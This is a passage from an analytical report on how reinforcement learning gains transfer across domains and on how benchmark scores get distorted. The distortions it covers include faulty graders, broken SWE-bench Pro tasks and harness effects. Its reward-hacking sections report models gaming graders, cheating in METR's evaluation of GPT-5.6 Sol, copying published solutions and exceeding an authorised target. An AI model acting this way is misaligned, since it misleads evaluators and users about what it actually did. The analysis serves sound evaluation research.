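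The team favours a version of the second explanation, in which gains carry over between tasks that call for similar steps of reasoning. To test it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each step as planning, setting up, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

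Here p and q are the shares of a given kind of step in the two domains, and J is 0 if both domains have the same mix of steps. J was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions.

This attempts to measure the distance between tasks, which any inference from similarity requires. It fits the finding that mathematics training improved coding. But J is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why knowledge training significantly improved mathematics performance while mathematics training did not improve performance on knowledge questions. Three distances are also too few to establish a rule.

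### More training and other starting models

The gap between trained and untrained domains widened as training continued. In a longer run on mathematics, performance in mathematics had risen by 1.7 points after 100 steps, 4.5 after 600 and 4.7 after 1,200. Performance in the untrained domains had fallen by 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 points at the same stages. Most of the widening happened in the first 600 steps, which made up one full pass through the data.

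The trend is steady, but the changes are small compared with the differences between runs. The first mathematics run, which made one pass through its data, lost 1.8 points outside mathematics, twice as much as the longer run had lost after one pass. In the longer run, the model scored about 73% on MATH-500 at all four checkpoints the paper lists, one every half pass, compared with 84.2% for the starting model. Because the score fell 11 points early and then stayed level, while the GSM8K score rose, the fall looks more like a difference in marking than a loss of mathematical ability.

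Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with another algorithm, called DAPO, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the starting model.

| Starting model and algorithm | Gain in maths | Change elsewhere | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard algorithm | 3.13 | −1.81 | −0.58 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 3.96 | −1.27 | −0.32 |
| Llama, standard algorithm | 6.47 | +1.41 | +0.22 |

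The paper emphasises that the gap between the two gains was about 5 points in every case, and concludes that transfer is consistently weak. But the Llama model did improve outside mathematics. A 5-point gap means that training helped less outside mathematics than within it, and training could still have helped on every kind of task.

A regulator could predict one gain from another only if a ratio like the one in the last column stayed constant, but that ratio changed sign when the researchers changed the starting model.

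Llama's score on MedQA rose from 20.1%, about what guessing would give, to 53.5%, but this may not reflect a gain in general capability. Training on mathematics problems does not add medical knowledge, so the model probably already had that knowledge and learned to give answers in a form that could be marked correct. Its score on MBPP, a coding benchmark, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

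Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about RL. They tested over 20 models trained to reason and found that many that had improved at mathematics had not improved at other kinds of task. The main exceptions were models trained by RL instead of supervised fine-tuning.

Their controlled experiment began with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had only been pretrained. The team gathered 47,000 mathematics problems and trained copies of the model in different ways:

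- One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer.
- Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions, with their reasoning, written by a larger Qwen model.

The team sorted the tests into mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical exams) and "non-reasoning" (such as conversation and following instructions). The table gives average scores.

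| Tests | Starting model | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

RL's average gain of 20.8 points in other reasoning is smaller than it looks, because about two thirds of it comes from ACPBench, a multiple-choice planning test. The starting model scored only 10.7% on that test, below what guessing would normally score. RL raised the score to 65.4% and fine-tuning raised it to 68.6%, presumably in part because both trained models had learned to give their answers in a form the grader accepted. On the other three tests, the average gain was 9.5 points after RL and 0.9 after fine-tuning. Excluding ACPBench therefore makes RL's advantage over fine-tuning clearer, even though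 it cuts RL's own gain by about half.

Gains also vary a lot between individual tests. RL added 15.1 points on graduate-level science and 10.9 on coding, but only 2.6 on HeadQA's medical exams and 0.8 on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

To compare models that started from different scores, the team defined a transferability index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

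A relative gain is the change divided by the starting score, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as 100%. The sign of the index is informative, but its size can mislead. A second fine-tuned copy, which imitated solutions without the long reasoning, scored 741.5 on other reasoning, while the RL copy scored 79.6. The second copy scored higher because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was very small for that copy, and not because it transferred better.

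Among the published models in the comparison, the index for non-reasoning tests was negative for all nine that used fine-tuning and positive for five of the six that used RL. Different starting points could help explain this result. All six RL models started from models that were only pretrained, while seven of the nine fine-tuned ones started from models that already followed instructions. A model that was only pretrained can gain a lot on such tests just by learning to respond properly, and one that already follows instructions has more to lose. The controlled experiment is better evidence because both copies started from the same model.

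### Why imitation forgets more

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. In RL the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly changes the probabilities of outputs it could already produce. Fine-tuning trains it to reproduce another model's text word by word, including phrases it would have been very unlikely to produce itself.

They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two models give the same probabilities to each possible next word. On mathematics problems, the divergence from the starting model was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after fine-tuning without long reasoning. On IFEval's instructions, it was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after the same fine-tuning. When a prompt asked for a resignation email, RL changed how the model ranked 14 of the tokens in its reply. Fine-tuning on long reasoning changed 158, many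 of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in the working of a mathematics problem.

Staying close to the starting model would explain why RL preserves old abilities, but not why it would improve them. An unchanged model would have a divergence of 0 from the starting model and gain nothing.

Fine-tuning might also have done better with other settings. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, was 50 times that of RL, although learning rates are not directly comparable between the two methods. Its training data covered only mathematics. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on 9 million varied examples, and it did better on two tests of instruction following than the original developer's finished version of the same model, whose training had included RL. The forgetting in the Qwen3 experiment may therefore come from imitating a narrow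 set of solutions rather than from imitation in general.

### How both papers can be right

Huan and colleagues ask whether gains from RL carry over better than gains from fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues ask whether RL helps as much outside the trained domain as inside it. Their results sound opposed but can both be true, because RL could easily carry over better than fine-tuning and still help much less outside the trained domain than inside it.

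They also started from different models. Hu and colleagues looked for starting models that could already follow basic instructions, though their Absolute Zero models were an exception. The Qwen3 model had only been pretrained, so almost any training that taught it to finish an answer properly would raise its scores generally. This would explain its large gains on ACPBench and on the conversation test CoQA, where RL raised its score from 10.0% to 28.2%. Those gains are therefore poor evidence of how much RL would improve a model that already answers well.

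The choice of tests explains more of the disagreement, since the results are fairly close where the tests are similar. Most of the convincing gains in the Qwen3 experiment were in science and coding, which, like mathematics, involve long chains of steps and definite answers. Scores on the one medical test barely improved. Hu and colleagues tested models on law, finance and medicine, and found little or no improvement there.

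Both papers therefore suggest that mathematics training helps with some technical subjects and does little for subjects that depend on specialised knowledge. Neither tested much beyond single written prompts. Their "unseen" domains covered new subjects, but the tasks often had a familiar format, in which the model reads a question, reasons and gives an answer that a program can check.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

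Much paid work requires a model to act as an agent, taking a series of actions and responding to their results. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between four simulated environments that work entirely through text:

- WebShop, an online shop in which the agent has to find a product that matches a request
- ALFWorld, a house in which it does chores such as slicing an apple
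- SciWorld, a laboratory in which it does experiments
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes a box to a target

The team, mostly based at Meta, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on one environment for 150 steps and tested it on the others. They ran each experiment three times. The model initially had almost no success in WebShop or SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. The table gives the results from that starting point and two properties of each environment.

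| Trained environment | Gain there (points) | Average change in the other three | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Training in one environment lowered the score in another in all 12 pairings, even when the two environments were similar. Training in ALFWorld, whose actions are close to SciWorld's, lowered the SciWorld score by 8 points, while training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered it by 5.

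Liu and colleagues propose that an environment does less damage if it gives the agent more information to sift through and requires longer plans. They measured the first by the length of each observation and the second by the number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as the maximum of 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban score high on both measures. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, and they call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

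Environments may differ in how much they reduce performance on other tasks simply because a model forgets more when it learns more. ALFWorld produced the largest gain and the largest average loss on other tasks, and SciWorld produced the smallest of both. To test this explanation, the team trained for longer on Sokoban and SciWorld. Sokoban's gain rose to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's, while its average loss rose from 3.7 to 4.7, still below ALFWorld's 6.7. SciWorld's gain rose to 41.8, and its average loss rose from 2.2 to 4.0. The environment therefore seems to matter, but the amount of learning accounts for some of the original difference in losses.

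The team next changed the environments by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the added text might describe a blue wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. This tests the idea more directly because the task stays the same. Across 15 comparisons from two starting points, scores on environments the model had not been trained on were about 3 points higher on average with the added text than without it. The largest improvement was in WebShop after training on Sokoban, where the score rose from 15.0% to 24.8%.

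That result is useful, but only one of the 15 scores was higher than the starting model's, so the added text reduced forgetting more than it produced transfer. If the team used shopping pages as the irrelevant text, WebShop was also not entirely new to the model.

Reasoning before each action also seemed to protect performance in other environments. Without it, training on Sokoban produced a larger gain in Sokoban (60.7 points instead of 35.7), but the model then scored lower in all three other environments. After training on ALFWorld, the WebShop score was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without. The models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so their lower scores could reflect worse learning, a harder test, or both. There were exceptions, such as a model trained on WebShop that did better at Sokoban without reasoning.

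In this study, "unseen" means unseen during the RL run. Three of the four environments had already appeared in the fine-tuning, so the results measure how well the model kept recently learned skills as much as how well it handled unfamiliar tasks. The agent got worse even though all four environments had a familiar format, in which it reads text and types an action.

### Training on a thousand synthetic environments

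Rufus-Air suggests the opposite. Chang and colleagues used eight stages to train a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active at a time. The fifth stage, called General Agent, was meant to teach general tool use. Its tasks came from about 1,000 synthetic environments, each with its own database and about 35 tools for reading or changing it. In one task, the agent creates a playlist of an artist's most popular songs. At the end of each task, the grader inspects the database and gives 1 for success or 0 for failure.

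The collection has 10,000 tasks. The team removed tasks that neither the model nor a stronger one ever solved, or that were too easy or too hard to learn from, leaving about 2,000. Training ran for 68 steps of 3,072 attempts each, about 209,000 in all.

| Test | Before the stage | After the stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 34.95 | 42.75 | 7.80 |
| Tau2-Retail | 74.00 | 83.80 | 9.80 |
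| GPQA (science) | 73.36 | 76.39 | 3.03 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 71.21 | 73.36 | 2.15 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 94.73 | 96.16 | 1.43 |
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 87.08 | 87.60 | 0.52 |

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on real servers, and its graders check the facts in the agent's final answer. In Tau2-Retail, the agent acts as a shop's customer-service assistant and another model plays the customer. The gains on both are large enough to take seriously. None of the six scores fell, but the gains on the other four benchmarks are less certain. An earlier evaluation of the model as it was before this stage gave 71.1 on GPQA instead of 73.36, so repeated measurements can differ by almost as much as the 3-point gain.

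The tests used different tasks, databases and tools from those in training, but the model worked in the same way. MCP-Atlas uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, as did the training environments. The team also ran both tests in the harness it had used for training. In Tau2-Retail, as in training, the agent looks up and changes records through tool calls, but here it also has to deal with a customer.

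The model had also practised agent tasks in earlier training stages. Nearly 40% of the examples in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, were general agent work, and one of the datasets is called AReaL-tau2-data, which suggests tasks modelled on Tau2. The team searched for copied test questions and found none from either benchmark. The team measured the gains after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not produce them directly, but RL may have made the model more reliable at something it had already been taught.

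The gains are therefore good evidence of transfer to new tools and tasks within a familiar way of working, but weaker evidence that the model learned to plan better in general, which Chang and colleagues' phrase "agentic transfer" might suggest. A control would have helped, such as the same amount of RL in a single environment, or the same tests in a harness the model had never used.

### Do small models say anything about frontier models?

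Findings from studies of an 8-billion-parameter model in a simulated kitchen may not apply to commercial training. Commercial developers train much larger models on many environments at once, and their starting models also differ in skill. These differences may not all have the same effect.

Model size is the least understood influence on how far gains carry over. Hu and colleagues say that larger models may overfit more to their training domain, but their results show no clear trend. Outside coding, the scores of the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Absolute Zero changed by +2.6, −23.3 and +24.3 points. These results can't be meaningfully extrapolated to a model a hundred times larger.

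Breadth of training probably matters more. A model trained in one environment may learn habits that work only there, as CoinRun agents did when they had too few levels. The Llama agent got worse elsewhere after training in one environment, while Rufus-Air improved after training in a thousand, as one would expect if breadth helps. But Rufus-Air was also larger, began with more skill and took tests closer to its training, so breadth may not be the reason it improved. The thousand environments also came from a single project and may be less varied than one would expect from their number.

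In a modest test of broad training, Hu and colleagues trained one copy of their small Qwen model on about 13,000 problems from each of the three domains. It gained 1.9 points in coding but lost 2.2 on knowledge questions and 3.6 in mathematics. Three domains were evidently not enough for broad gains, though most of the loss in mathematics came from MATH-500, whose scores in these later runs are suspect.

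Broad training can also hide a lack of transfer, because a model trained on many domains will look general as long as the tests stay within them. In a small example from the agent experiments, Liu and colleagues also trained a model that had skipped the fine-tuning and had only 20 steps of RL on WebShop. Training on Sokoban cut this model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the fine-tuned model's score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The fine-tuning data had included WebShop but not Sokoban. After training on WebShop, the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's stayed level (12.5% to 12.8%). Broad preparation protected the skills it included and seems to have left another one more exposed. If frontier models behave the same way, their losses will be in work that has no training environment and often no benchmark either.

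The third difference, the skill of the starting model, makes the largest score changes in these papers hard to apply to frontier models. Many of them come from models that could not present an answer properly before RL, or stopped doing so afterwards. Frontier models rarely have that problem on familiar kinds of test, so RL should produce fewer large changes in their scores, up or down. It is unclear whether the smaller, more believable effects would also shrink.

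The small models show that RL can raise a score in one domain while lowering it in another, and that the same training can help or harm other domains depending on the starting model. Neither finding gives a rate of transfer that a regulator could apply to a commercial model. To measure one, researchers could train copies of one large model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments for the same number of steps, then test them on tasks with unfamiliar tools, formats and harnesses. If breadth of training produces general skill, the gain on those tasks should grow with the number of environments. Researchers could reasonably start from Rufus-Air's published recipe, since they can obtain its starting model and much of its data.

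## Faulty graders, reward hacking and test software

Any mistake in a grader makes scores less accurate. In reinforcement learning, it also changes the model, because training makes whatever the grader accepts more likely. If the grader accepts work that does not meet the task's requirements, the model learns to produce more of it, which is called reward hacking. This habit will also raise the model's score on any benchmark whose grader has the same weakness.

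### How a flawed check shapes training

Coding tasks show this most clearly. Builders of training sets often make tasks the same way as SWE-bench Verified, from a request to an open-source project and the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. The model earns a reward of 1 if its patch (its changes to the code) passes all the hidden tests, and 0 otherwise. Before adding a task, builders usually check only that the old code fails the tests and the developers' solution passes, so the tests might still reject other correct patches or accept wrong ones.

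In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training set of this kind. They had models from Anthropic and OpenAI look for errors, and counted an error only if it could be demonstrated by running code. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged, the tests rejected a correct patch. On a cleaned part of the set, 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong because they broke something the tests did not cover. Whether a rejected patch was a reasonable answer to the request was still a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the test requirements that the models had flagged, and agreed in 33 cases that the task did not determine what the test required.

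One task asked for a warning when people used an outdated feature of pandas, a data-analysis library. The request did not say how to word the warning, but a hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because of the wording. The average reward was 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so under group relative policy optimisation the two that passed had an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training therefore pushed the model towards a sentence it could only have remembered or guessed, and away from four warnings that met the request.

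To see how such errors affect scores, the team trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 of the original tasks and separately on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. In a third version, they added tests designed to catch wrong patches. The table gives average pass@1 over three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
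| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the flawed tasks seems to have held scores back by 2 or 3 points, although runs of the same kind differed by about that much. It did not inflate the scores, so learning the quirks of one set of tests does not automatically help with another.

The added tests made no detectable difference, but these benchmarks were unlikely to reveal one. Their own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that stops writing such patches does not score higher. The model had also barely adapted to the added tests, which covered only 143 of the 512 tasks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives mathematical conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the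 wrong answers a grader accepts, so someone has to check some of the answers by other means.

RL also seems to make models more likely to exploit a grader when they can. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want, such as inventing a summary of a missing article. They compared four open-weight models with their versions before RL reasoning training. In every pair, the trained version exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which may reflect how much of the training was on code. Some of the increase comes from greater competence, because the earlier versions sometimes could not get far enough in a task to exploit it.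 One of the four models also had another kind of training between the two versions.

A model receives no reward for its score on an outside evaluation, so any cheating there has to come from habits it already has. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that models learn to cheat during training and continue to do so in evaluations because the tasks, METR presumes, resemble training environments.

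### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. The evaluation measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

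| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

A hypothetical case shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first figure puts the time horizon below 20 hours and the other two put it above. If cheating is concentrated in the longest tasks, how the evaluator counts it has a large effect on the estimate.

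METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, but that understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and produces a number far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. All three numbers also depend on METR having caught the cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

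METR fell back on other evidence. It concluded from benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That is reasonable, but it means that METR judged the model partly by scores on tests it had not run itself. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

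The evaluation did not include a version of Sol from before RL, so the difference between 11 and 270 hours can't be used to estimate how much RL inflated the result. A run in which the model cheated may still be evidence of hacking ability, even if it is little evidence of software engineering ability, because getting round a test environment takes some of the same skill as breaking into other software.

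Models are also harder to compare if one cheats more than the other. OpenAI reports that, on a test it designed itself, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. If Astra also cheats less on other tests, counting cheating as failure will exaggerate its improvement over Sol, and counting cheating as success will understate it.

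### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, which put the number at 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the total could be higher.

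Three of the four faults lower scores because they can make a good patch fail. Some tests require a detail of the developers' own solution, some requests leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, and some requests point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth fault, tests that check too little, raises scores by letting an incomplete patch pass. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

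A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks. Even if it passed all 482 tasks that the engineers did not call broken, it must also have passed at least 105 that they called broken. Tests that check too little can explain at most about 69 of those, so the model must have passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. Using the agents' figures, the number is at least 26. The model may sometimes have made the same choices as the developers by chance, but it could also have remembered their solution or looked it up.

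According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied answers from the projects' recorded history. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so a model can copy an answer it was capable of working out. It failed the other 114, which amount to nearly 16 points on a 731-task benchmark.

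Dan and colleagues published their repaired version of the benchmark in October 2026. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. They accepted a rewritten request only after a second engineer had solved the task from the new text alone.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the request leaves out | 119 | 22 | Lower |
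| Request contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Lower |
| Grading software or set-up decides the result | 228 | 19 | Lower |
| Request gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Raise |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Raise |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The team repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%, but this figure is not an estimate of how many were broken. In 223 of them, the only specific change was to grading files, often so that the software would run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. An individual's audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15 to 24% of the original tasks as unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than OpenAI's "broken", which also includes tasks that are easy to pass because their tests are weak.

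On the 642 tasks in the new version, the best of the 11 systems tested scored 99.4% and the weakest scored 87.2%. Faults in the original benchmark had clearly caused some of the earlier failures. The team looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system tested on the original version had failed the same 18 of these tasks, and all the leading systems can now solve 15 of those 18. The faults had made the systems look less capable than they were, though the new scores may still partly reflect memorization, because the original solutions were public before the models were trained.

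Faulty tasks cannot account for the whole rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken are 34% of the benchmark, so they could have added at most 34 of the 57 points, and only if the first model failed all of them and the last passed them all. At least 23 points or so therefore came from tasks that nobody had found fault with. Copying and memory could explain some of those points, so the gain in skill could be smaller than 23 points.

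Other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found 219 design flaws in ten popular tests of AI agents. The model developer Poolside, in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), says the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating to some degree. It patched them, reviewed its own models' runs and found no significant cheating. Determining whether a grader's flaw actually inflated a score therefore requires examining the runs.

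### One model, two harnesses

A harness can change a score as much as a faulty grader can. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's standard harness. It scored 99.9% on the same games in a harness that used OpenAI's own methods of managing context (the text and other information available to a model as it works). The scores measure how efficiently the model completes the games compared with people.

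The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
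| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

On a sceptical reading, the adapter does part of the test for the model, since the challenge includes working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, remembering what has been learned and choosing what to write down. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also criticises comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. That comparison was widely repeated, including in TNW's own coverage.

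OpenAI had given the opposite interpretation before Astra's release. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every move. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in its products.

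OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests and found the adapter faster and usually cheaper. The two settings are general features and contain nothing about the games, so "test-specific help" is the wrong description. The adapter score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do for a customer. The low standard score still shows a real limitation. Astra lost 36 points at maximum effort when it had to manage its memory in a less familiar way, much as a model can lose points when a question's format changes.

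It is unclear which of the two settings matters more. The adapter still added 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so better handling of the history may explain most of that gain. Testing each setting separately would settle the question, and giving other companies' models equivalent features would show how much of Astra's lead remains.

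The choice of harness matters less for whether Astra improved on Sol, since the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the standard harness alone. ARC Prize saw Astra write unusually compact notes on the rules and its plans, which would help a great deal in a harness that keeps only notes. We cannot tell from the scores whether Astra learned to do this from practice on similar games or from more varied work.

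### Passing tests and writing acceptable code

Even a sound automatic test checks only part of what makes code useful. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, also care about readability, documentation and whether a change will cause trouble later. METR has twice compared maintainers' standards with automatic tests.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none that a maintainer could accept as it stood. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, though only one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average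 to fix a passing submission, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work. Passing the tests was therefore evidence of substantial progress, but not of a finished job.

METR suggested that RL with verifiable rewards might widen this gap by making models improve faster at what a program can check than at what it can't. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) offers some evidence on that. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 PRs written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

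The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR allowed for this strictness by dividing every approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower on average than those from the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to failure to fix the problem.

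The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

For judging gains, the trend in the maintainers' scores matters more than the gap between them and the test scores. If each new model had only become better at passing tests, the maintainers' scores would have stayed flat. They rose, but by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap may not be widening. Some of the progress was also in code quality,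 which the tests could not measure. This was the main improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

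## Estimating general ability from many benchmarks and private tests

The strongest argument for relying on public benchmarks is that combining dozens of them should cancel out most of the distortions in their scores, if those distortions differ between benchmarks. A leaked question set, a familiar format or a faulty grader usually affects only one benchmark or a few. A model that had only learned the quirks of SWE-bench Verified would stand out because its other scores would not have risen as much.

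### Item response theory

A plain average of benchmark scores is a poor measure of ability, because models rarely take all the same tests and 50% on a hard test is a better result than 50% on an easy one. Item response theory, a statistical method developed for human exams, handles both problems by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. In its simplest form, the one-parameter model,

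P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7.

Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, whose questions all have a difficulty of 0, and scored 73%. Its ability is about 1, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. Model B has taken only a hard test and scored 50%. To compare them, an evaluator needs a third model that took both tests. Suppose it scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. The first score means its ability is 2, and the second means the hard test's difficulty is also 2. B also scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is 2 as well. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easy test and that A would score 27% on the hard one.

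Real scores never fit the formula perfectly, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that come closest to all the results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method to publish a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It applies the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions and adds a slope for each benchmark:

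expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A benchmark with a steep slope sharply separates models of similar ability, but only within a narrow range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
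| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end provide little information about ability. One inflated score could noticeably raise the index of a model with four results, but hardly affects the index of a model with 20.

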